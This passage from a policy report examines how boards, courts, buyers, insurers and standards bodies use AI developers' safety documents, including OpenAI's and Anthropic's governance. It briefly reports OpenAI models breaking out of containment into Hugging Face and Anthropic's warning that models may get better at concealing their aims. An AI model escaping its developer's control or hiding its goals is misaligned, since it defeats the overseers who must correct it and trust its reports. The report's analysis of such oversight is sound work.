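The board's Safety and Security Committee comes last. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. But the framework does not require OpenAI to routinely send the committee either report, so a director might have to know that a worrying report exists before asking for it. There is also some doubt about whether the team at the start of the chain still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial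 Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The committee has stronger powers under another document. In October 2025 OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit. California's attorney general agreed not to object, and OpenAI made these commitments, among others, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

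- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives all the safety information its directors receive.
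- The committee can halt a release even if the risk thresholds would allow it.

Because of the last commitment, the committee can't end its work just because a model has a reassuring rating. Even if a chief executive points out that the model is below Critical, the committee can still stop it, and would have to explain why it didn't.

The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a September review co-written by Nathan Calvin of Encode for Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The coalition found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. It also could not establish whether anyone had told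 the committee about the earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The coalition is hardly neutral, but some of its points are easy to check. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or said what counts as a "safety and security" action, so an outsider can't tell whether the right covers only releases or also risky internal tests. In early September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit's board was mostly overseeing its own members. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, a condition that also appears in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

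### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic's board receives a fuller document, the risk report, along with the internal feedback on it, but usually after management has made its decision. The directors can still reverse that decision, as any Delaware board can.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. As written, this duty is looser than that of OpenAI's directors, who must not consider profit when deciding safety questions.

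The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the "authorized" directors. That word is easy to overlook, but it means that vacant seats count toward the majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats in early October, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

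The trustees can't stop a release themselves. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. They could replace directors who they thought had ignored a danger, but the model might be on sale long before the new directors met. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain key board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). That may not help with a release that management approves without a board vote.

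Others may be able to override the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that said a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. In their post, loops found no such power in the certificate and supposed it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. After the offering, a single share held by the founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

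| Who | Power over a release | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | The group's recommendation and its reasons |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt it | Reports it asks for; its chair also gets the company board's safety information |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | The risk report and internal feedback |
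| Anthropic's board | Can overrule management | The same, usually after the decision |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly | The risk reports |

### The duty of oversight

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to watch for trouble. This duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of making illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings central risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings, but not if they are merely careless.

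Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, so a person injured by a model would receive nothing from them. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so if its committee failed in its duty, the attorneys general would be the most likely to act.

For years, lawsuits accusing directors of neglecting oversight almost always failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. Blue Bell answered that it had complied with food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court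 held that this wasn't enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own system for monitoring it.

Controlling a dangerous model is arguably just as central to a company that sells little besides AI models. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups, which would fix one of Blue Bell's failings. OpenAI already has such a committee, but it helps only if warnings reach it. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. If no rule required staff to report such signs to the committee, OpenAI had a version of Blue Bell's problem. If there was a rule and someone misjudged the signs, the directors would probably have a good defense.

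A developer's directors would have another defense, because Delaware judges are more willing to apply the duty of oversight to lawbreaking than to ordinary business risk. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The board had apparently gone two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge called its reporting system subpar but found no bad faith and no violation of law by the company.

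SB 53 weakens that defense in AI cases. Since January, a large developer that breaks its own framework has also broken California law, and Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. However, SB 53 applies only to the framework a developer publishes to comply with it. In announcing its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements." A director who let the company ignore the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt at Critical might therefore be letting it break a promise but not the law.

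### What a court might call a warning

A red flag, in legal terms, is a warning that directors should have acted on. Most of a system card would not qualify, because the duty of oversight does not forbid a company to take risks. A director who reads that a risk is "low, but still not negligible" learns that management considered the danger and accepted it. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts, so a reassuring card is more likely to help them in court than hurt them.

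A technical document can still contain a red flag. A 2019 case concerned Clovis Oncology, a company testing a lung cancer drug. The clinical trial's protocol counted a tumor's response only if a later scan confirmed it. Shareholders alleged that management was publishing figures that included unconfirmed responses, and that the board's papers showed this. The judge let the claim continue, noting that the drug was central to the company and that the directors had the expertise to understand the reports.

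The directors in *Clovis* could compare a number with a written rule. A director reading Anthropic's September card has no such rule for deciding whether a model's faults keep it below the CB-2 threshold. But if the card showed that the company had skipped a test its framework required, the comparison would be just as easy. The case also suggests that a machine-learning professor will find it harder than a retired banker to claim not to have understood. That seems fair, though it gives experts a reason not to join boards.

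A summary could warn directors if it shows what has changed, as Anthropic did when it rated misalignment risk "low rather than very low" in September. Directors also need to know how far they can trust the rating. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their aims. If that happens, a "low" rating next year will be weaker evidence than the same rating this year.

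A threshold rating is the best candidate of the three because it comes with an instruction. When OpenAI wrote in August that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a director could tell from that sentence and the framework's instruction to halt that the next questions were whether development had stopped and who had specified the safeguards that would let it resume. Directors who received the rating and asked nothing would be in a difficult position if Astra later caused serious harm. OpenAI did respond to the warning by slowing its work on Astra.

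An accident is a clearer warning than a rating. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX. She treated the first crash as a red flag and found it plausible that the board had accepted management's assurances about the plane instead of looking into its safety. By that reasoning, OpenAI's directors would find it much harder after the Hugging Face breach to say that another escape surprised them.

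### Reports from the company's own staff

Directors will also hear from employees. Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), requires large developers to set up a process for anonymous internal reports by January 1, 2027. Employees can use it to disclose information that they believe in good faith shows the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company must tell the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done.

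At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and updates with its officers and directors, except for anyone accused in a report. The Act requires the company to share "each report" and each update, so a company that sent the board only a summary would risk violating it, although Pao and colleagues describe what the directors receive as a summary.

SB 53 has imposed a duty very similar to Connecticut's since January 2026, so directors of the largest developers should already be getting such reports. In Connecticut, only employees whose work involves assessing or managing certain severe dangers can use the process. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out a model evading its developer's control, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) points out. The fine is at most $1,000 per violation, which is negligible for a large developer.

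The greater legal risk comes from having the reports on file. They would be as useful in an oversight suit as in a fraud suit, because they show what each director was told and when. Officers are also at risk, since a Delaware judge held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that they owe a duty of oversight too.

An employee's report may also be the safety document a director finds easiest to understand. A director can understand "The biology filter has been off since Friday and nobody is working on it" without an expert, and can find out whether it is true. Some reports will be mistaken, and others will come from people with a grievance. A board that receives forty in a quarter could overlook the one that matters. The updates help, because a serious report that nobody is investigating should stand out.

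Before suing, shareholders of a Delaware company can often inspect the board's minutes and the papers directors used to make decisions. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep those records brief. But brief records are risky too, because the court in *Marchand* relied partly on the lack of regular food safety discussion in the minutes. Directors are probably safest with a record that shows a warning, the questions they asked about it and the answers they got.

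### Companies that only use the models

The duty of oversight also applies to the directors of a Delaware company that buys AI from someone else, but the main risks they must oversee are those of the company's own business. A company that runs hospitals has to monitor patient safety. If Claude helps its doctors choose doses, the board needs some way to learn if the advice has hurt a patient, but it doesn't need to know how Mythos 5.1 scored on virology. A retailer that uses the same model to write product descriptions may have no AI risk that a court would call mission critical.

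Most boards don't seem well prepared even for this. In a 2025 Deloitte survey of nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda. The same year, the National Association of Corporate Directors found that 62% of the US public-company boards it surveyed set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, but only 27% had written AI oversight into a committee's charter. Respondents were describing their own boards, and neither survey tested whether they could interpret a system card. The figures are also more than a year old, and boards have probably learned something since.

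General guidance for directors includes a 2024 guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Human Technology Institute, which tells them to find out where their company uses AI, who is accountable for it and how management monitors it. The advice is sensible, but it won't help a director who finds a developer's 210-page card in the board papers. Directors appear to have no widely used guide to reading such a card. In practice they depend on management, which may have chosen the model and may want to keep it.

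### What a short rating hides

A director with an hour for the board papers will read a rating but probably not a system card. Ratings can also be explained in plain words that any director can follow. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it explained that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step."

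The plain version is easier to read than the framework's definition partly because it leaves out the difficult words. It drops "of all severity levels" and changes "critical systems" to "well-protected systems." People argued over both of the original phrases, among others, after the Hugging Face breach. A director who learned the threshold from the plain version would think it was easier to reach than it is under the framework.

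A single rating also covers very different models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February because it couldn't rule that level out. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a part in the July breach, was also rated High. A board that saw only the two ratings would have had no reason to worry more about the second model than the first.

Ratings hide accumulation too. Suppose "low" means a 0.5% chance of a serious accident from each release, and a company makes ten releases in two years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. Each release deserved its rating, and a board that looked only at the ratings would never have considered the 5%. (The 0.5% is invented, because developers don't attach a number to the word.)

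The board of a company that only uses AI may not find what it wants to know in a developer's rating. A bank's directors, for example, may want to know whether Astra will misread a loan application, which its Critical rating doesn't measure. But the rating is still a warning that attackers may soon have better tools, which matters even if the bank never buys Astra.

A developer's board would still do better to start with the rating than the card, because a director who doesn't finish the card may never find the warning in it. But the rating should come with a page explaining how sure the testers were, what has changed since the last model, which promises the rating triggers, whether the company has kept them, and who disagreed. Anthropic already sends its board the internal feedback along with the risk report. A director who can't judge a virology score can still ask why two of the company's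 scientists thought the rating was wrong.

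## Using safety documents to buy and insure AI

Unlike a juror, a hospital buying an AI model can refuse to sign until the developer turns a statement in its system card into a contractual promise. But the hospital first has to work out what it needs to know, and much of that won't be in the card.

### What the card leaves out

Suppose the hospital wants Fable 5.1 to draft discharge summaries, which tell patients what drugs to take at home. The main question is how often the model will get a dose wrong. Anthropic can't answer that in a system card because it hasn't seen the hospital's notes or the software its staff will use, so the hospital would have to run its own test. If the model made no dosing errors in 300 old cases, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. But a hospital that writes 40,000 summaries a year could still get nearly 400 wrong doses, so a doctor would have to check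 the summaries.

The result would also apply only to the model the hospital tested, and developers replace their models often. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On September 30 Anthropic told developers that it would retire the model on November 30, and recommended a successor. Customers had 61 days' notice, but they couldn't learn from it whether the successor would do their work as well as the old model.

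Nor does a card settle who pays when something goes wrong. That is usually in the contract, and software companies commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year and a patient harmed by a wrong dose wins $3 million from it, the hospital might recover no more than $200,000 from the vendor. (The patient never agreed to that limit and could still sue the developer for negligence.)

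### How a card becomes part of a contract

A system card doesn't become part of a contract just because the buyer read it. Commercial contracts usually state that they contain the whole agreement, which generally keeps out earlier statements, though it may not protect a vendor that lied. To make a card binding, the contract has to identify it and make clear that the parties mean to be bound by it. The exact wording matters a great deal:

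| Wording in the contract | What the buyer could enforce | If the developer later revises the document |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the card, and "this is the entire agreement" | Usually nothing in the card | No effect on the contract |
| "Vendor will provide its current system card" | Delivery of a card | The buyer gets the new one |
| "The attached card is accurate" | The card's statements of fact, as of signing | The old statements still count, but only for the old model |
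| "Vendor will follow its safety policy, as amended" | Whatever the policy currently requires | The promise changes too |
| "Vendor will maintain the safeguards in Schedule A" | The listed safeguards | No effect unless the buyer agrees |

The words "as amended" are easy to miss. A customer who agreed in January to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "as amended" would have seen it change several times since. A court might not let a developer use an amendment to excuse an earlier breach or to escape its obligations altogether. But a buyer who agreed to future amendments would find it hard to object to a routine change.

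Attaching a dated card avoids that problem, but the card doesn't cover later models. For example, a contract that attached the September card for Fable 5.1 would contain no claims about Fable 5.2. The hospital would do better to list the safeguards it depends on, require a new card with each new model, and keep the right to end the contract if the new model fails its tests.

Developers can fairly object to a contract that bars changes to a safeguard, because if someone finds a way around a filter, the developer needs to change it that day for every customer, without asking a hospital's lawyers. A promise not to weaken the protection would allow such changes, but the two sides would need a way to tell whether a change had weakened it. A small hospital may also have to accept the standard terms. And putting "low, but still not negligible" into a contract makes the phrase binding but no easier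 to test.

### What federal agencies have to ask for

The US government has far more bargaining power than a hospital. In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on buying AI.

The April memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), never mentions model or system cards. It only encourages agencies to seek documentation that helps them understand a system and track its performance. But agencies must, as far as practicable, test the systems vendors offer. For independent evaluations, they must use data they choose themselves. This data should resemble the data in real use, and the vendor should not be able to see it. OMB also encourages contracts that require a vendor to restore the previous version if a new one falls short.

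The December memorandum, M-26-04, does name the cards. According to Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, an agency buying a large language model must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- "model, system, and/or data cards"
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

However, OMB wants the card for a narrow purpose. Agencies are supposed to use the documents to check that a model is truthful and politically neutral, because the memorandum carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI." An official could do that without reading the chapters on weapons or misalignment. An agency may use the documents more broadly to compare offers if it told vendors so in its invitation. OMB doesn't prescribe a format for the cards, and it accepts that an agency buying through a reseller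 may get less information, because the reseller depends on the developer's cooperation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

M-26-04 also tells agencies to call these requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of a material requirement can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and an employee can bring the suit and keep a share. But the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* (2016) that the government's label doesn't by itself make a requirement material. Courts also consider whether the breach would have affected payment. If officials knew that a card was wrong and paid anyway, the contractor would have strong evidence that the error wasn't material.

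The Department of Energy has made OMB's request a contractual duty. Under the clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a vendor must document a system's capabilities, limitations and known risks, and maintain that documentation for the life of the contract. It must also give written notice before making material changes to its safety policies that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the outputs. If the vendor doesn't fix a breach in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future buyers or seek to end the contract. A vendor that left out a serious weakness it knew about would be in breach of contract, which is much simpler to argue than fraud. The clause doesn't cover the management and operating contracts under which companies run most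 of the department's national laboratories.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from. After two drafts, it issued its own AI clause at the end of September, effective October 19. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its regulations, so it can use the clause now and go through formal rulemaking later (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog of approved vendors on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

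The clause covers most of what the hospital was missing. The government can run its own automated tests on the system as set up for its users, rather than on a demonstration copy. Before replacing a model, the vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the successor alongside it, with the successor's documentation, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this, but warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. The protection is also weaker when another company controls the model. In that case, the vendor must pass on the retirement notice within five business days of receiving it and use its best efforts to get access to the successor.

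Notice of other changes may come too late to prevent harm. A vendor has seven days after identifying a material change to report it if the change weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The June draft had required 30 days' notice before a planned material change, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A developer that has to fix a filter overnight could not have given that much notice. But under the seven-day rule, an agency using a model to answer veterans' questions might get a week of bad answers before learning that the guardrails were weaker.

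If the government ends a contract for cause, GSA's clause caps what the vendor owes for decommissioning the system at 25% of the affected order. The cap doesn't settle who pays if the system hurts someone. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a box, so a vendor can't use its standard terms to take back what it gave up in the clause.

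Some of the wording would be hard for anyone to apply. GSA removed its list of "unbiased AI principles," but a vendor must still, on request, supply documentation and testing methods tied to those principles. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content." In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase means. She wanted requirements that "can be understood by contractors and by the relatively educated public."

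### A standard fact sheet for cities and counties

Local governments have tried a shorter document. San José founded the GovAI Coalition (no relation to the GovAI research center) in November 2023, and the coalition says it had more than 850 public agencies as members by August 2025. Vendors fill in its *FactSheet for AI Systems* during the purchase. They describe what the system does, where it is meant to be used, how they trained it, and which features the buyer can configure, including the default settings. The agency's chief AI officer, or whoever does that job, is supposed to review the answers.

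Frontier system cards rarely answer the question about settings, which matters to a buyer because a filter may be optional. The form also describes the product on sale, such as a translation service, rather than the underlying model. That suits a city better, but a vendor that built its service on someone else's model may know little more about the model than the developer has published.

The coalition published standard contract clauses to go with the form, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported in an article with a co-author who works for San José. The form alone gives a city only the vendor's description of its product, but a city that also signs suitable clauses can enforce them. San Francisco has gone further by publishing answers about AI use as a dataset, the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. City departments and vendors must answer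 22 standard questions about the AI they use, so anyone can compare how two vendors answered the same question, which is close to impossible with two system cards.

### Whether buyers use the documents

*Analyzing the Efficacy of Vendor Self-reports for Vetting Public-sector AI* (Kuehnert et al., 2026) notes that there is little research on how anyone produces, reads or uses such documents. The study drew on interviews with vendors and public officials about the coalition's form, along with an analysis of completed copies, and found that the form had to serve conflicting purposes. These purposes could conflict when, for instance, a vendor fills in the form to win a sale and an official reads it to find faults. No published survey appears to have asked buyers whether they read frontier system cards.

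An audit of 13 federal AI purchases suggests that many agencies would struggle to use a card if they did read it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that officials at all five agencies it studied had too little access to technical experts. Staff on one Department of Veterans Affairs project struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors. Defense officials couldn't hold vendors on the Maven program to weekly deliverables because the early contracts lacked clear requirements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to save time on one purchase, and then couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award.

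The contracts in the audit date from before OMB's memoranda, so these failures aren't evidence against the new rules. But they suggest that asking for a card won't achieve much unless the agency also has someone who can read it and a contract that lets it act. Some agencies are building that ability. GSA officials running USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models, told the auditors that they run their own tests on leading models and repeat them over time.

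### Insurers

If the vendor's liability is capped, the hospital may hope its insurer will cover the rest. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have more reason than most readers to find out what a safety document means. Some exclude the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer refuse general liability claims for injury or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any claim involving AI. It is written for several kinds of liability policy, including directors' and officers'. Many other policies don't mention AI at all, and the hospital may not learn whether its malpractice policy covers a model's mistake until it makes a claim.

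Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals for $1 million each, and each hospital has a 1% chance each year of claiming the full amount. The average cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is well under 1%. But if every hospital uses the same model and all the claims would come from a single hidden flaw, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but a $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

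A system card is more useful for this question than for the hospital's question about doses, because it describes the model, which is where a shared flaw would be. If attackers can get past Fable 5.1's refusals at one hospital, they can probably do it at the others. An underwriter still can't price the risk from the card, because it doesn't give the probability that many customers will be harmed together.

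Underwriters tend to ask about the customer's own practices, such as where it uses AI, who checks the output and what the vendor has agreed to pay for. Their forms and pricing are mostly private, so it is hard to know how many look at system cards. Some specialists test the AI system themselves. In 2025 Armilla, which arranges cover through Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy that can pay when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The insurer and the customer must agree on a test and a score beforehand, which avoids most of the arguments a word like "low" would cause.

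Certificates can also help a customer get insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1 standard for AI agents combines outside audits and testing with access to insurance. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a more general international standard, shows that an organization has a system for managing AI. A company could hold that certificate while using a model that gets drug doses wrong, because the auditor checks the company's processes and not each model's answers.

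A customer that gives an insurer a wrong answer can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication (a second check besides a password). The two sides agreed to void the policy. In some states an insurer can void a policy even over an honest mistake, if the mistake was important enough. An insurer could make the same argument against a hospital that copied its description of its safeguards from the card for Mythos 5.1 when its staff were using Fable 5.2.

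## Proposals for common terms, standard reports and outside checks

Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have proposed shared definitions of danger for frontier models, standard forms for reporting tests, and audits by outsiders who can examine more than what a developer publishes. Their aim is similar to that of an insurer and a customer who agree on a test and a score before a policy begins, so that they have less to argue about after a loss.

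### One word for several dangers

With common terms, a purchaser could compare two developers' ratings without first learning two private vocabularies. At present even a single word can mislead, as "critical" does:

| Developer | Levels of danger | Meaning of "critical" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | The upper level, at which OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards |
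| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Any threshold in the framework, including the lowest |
| Meta, in its 2025 framework | Moderate, High, Critical | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so Meta stops development |
| Anthropic | CB-1, CB-2 and two others | Not the name of a level |

If OpenAI rated one model Critical and Google DeepMind said another had reached a Critical Capability Level, a bank's purchasing office might wrongly conclude that the two were equally dangerous. The office also could not compare either model with Claude on cyberattacks, because none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers them.

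Biology would be the easiest place to start using common terms. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both describe a model that helps people with basic technical training to make weapons. The companies would still have to agree on details such as the baseline for measuring that help, which for OpenAI is the tools available in 2021.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with the risk-management standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under those standards, a company judges a risk by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The developers mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, and rarely explain how likely that ability is to cause harm. In aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in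 114,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft. Nobody can compare CB-1 with a figure like that, or tell whether a company's threshold for weapons marks the same risk as its threshold for automated research.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend tying each threshold to likelihood and severity, and making the levels consistent across dangers. A director could then ask why the company accepted more risk in one area than in another. But developers have almost no accident records for engineered weapons or escaped models, whereas airlines have decades of them, so a developer that followed this advice today would have to publish guesses. Even a guessed number would help a board more than the word "low," because a director could ask where it came from.

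Adopting ISO's vocabulary would also cause some confusion. Risk managers use "risk evaluation" to mean deciding whether a measured risk is acceptable, but AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test. A director with ISO training who asked for the evaluation of Mythos 5.1 might receive a table of virology scores. ISO also has more than one definition of "risk." Its general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while its standard for medical devices defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

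### What regulators and standards bodies have settled

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has gone furthest toward a shared vocabulary. Its glossary mostly defines process terms. For example, it specifies which of a company's commitments make up "systemic risk assessment," so the Commission could identify a step that a company had skipped. It also defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice." A judge could do little with that definition, because the forefront moves and specialists disagree about where it is. The Code leaves each signatory to set its own danger levels.

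The Code helps with one question from the July dispute over OpenAI, whether a "model" includes many copies working together. Signatories accept that they should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available to it, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable.

In *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR wrote a framework for an imaginary developer and marked whether each passage came from the EU rules, California's SB 53 or neither, so a company lawyer can see what each law demands. METR warns that the example is not state of the art and may not reduce risks to acceptable levels, but its threshold for cyberattacks is clearer than most in real frameworks. A model reaches the threshold if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A juror could understand that, and an evaluator could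 test it once someone had chosen the challenges.

Standards bodies have been more cautious. In its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation*, NIST, the US standards agency, planned a general framework without detailed instructions because methods are changing so fast. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, asked NIST to add a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models and offered its own reports as a starting point. ISO/IEC, the joint effort of two international standards organizations, has drafted a specification on checking AI systems that covers mathematical proof and simulation, methods that suit a self-driving car better than a question about virology. European standards bodies are mainly writing for the AI Act's high-risk uses, so their work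 will matter more for the hospital's discharge software than for anyone reading a capability threshold.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, is the most practical guidance so far. It advises outside evaluators to write down exactly what they will measure and what they will leave out before they start testing. It also advises them to check whether a test is "saturated," meaning that strong models all score so well that the test no longer separates them. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. But it covers only automated tests and does not explain how to interpret the results, which is where readers of a system card most need help.

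### Standard forms for reporting a test

A standard form can't make a test better, but it can show a reader where information is missing. Three proposed forms would answer different questions:

| Form | Who fills it in | What a non-specialist could find |
|---|---|---|
| Audit card | The evaluators | Who chose and paid them, what access they had, and when their findings expire |
| STREAM | The developer | What score would rule a danger in or out, how human experts did, and who disagreed about the result |
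| Hazard-Aware System Card | The maker of a finished AI system | Which known hazards affect the system, and which version fixed them |

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators report six things: who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations for each. The researchers scored 20 existing reports on these points from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored lowest on payment and selection, at 0.15, and on access, at 0.35. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model, so a purchaser who reads a report months after the test can't tell whether the findings still apply.

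The researchers also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. Some said that policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to read the reports closely, so the reports are more useful to other evaluators. An audit card would include a summary for non-technical readers and definitions of key terms. But the scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for that item.

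*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed with advice from 23 experts. A developer would state which results would prove its conclusion wrong and whether it had decided this in advance. Mowshowitz could not find such a threshold for CB-2. The developer would also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail was too dangerous to publish, the developer could show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead.

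*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, at least one report fully met eight. Another eight were met only partly, and no report met the remaining seven, which included stating what would prove a conclusion wrong. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the gaps don't show that the developers ignored it.

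The missing details can change what a score means. On one virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a lay reader would have concluded that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. The test's designers later ran a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. They recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report. Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have tied on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

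Anthropic's September card would do well on some of the criteria. For example, it describes the 57 people in the RNA comparison. No leading developer appears to have committed to the whole checklist.

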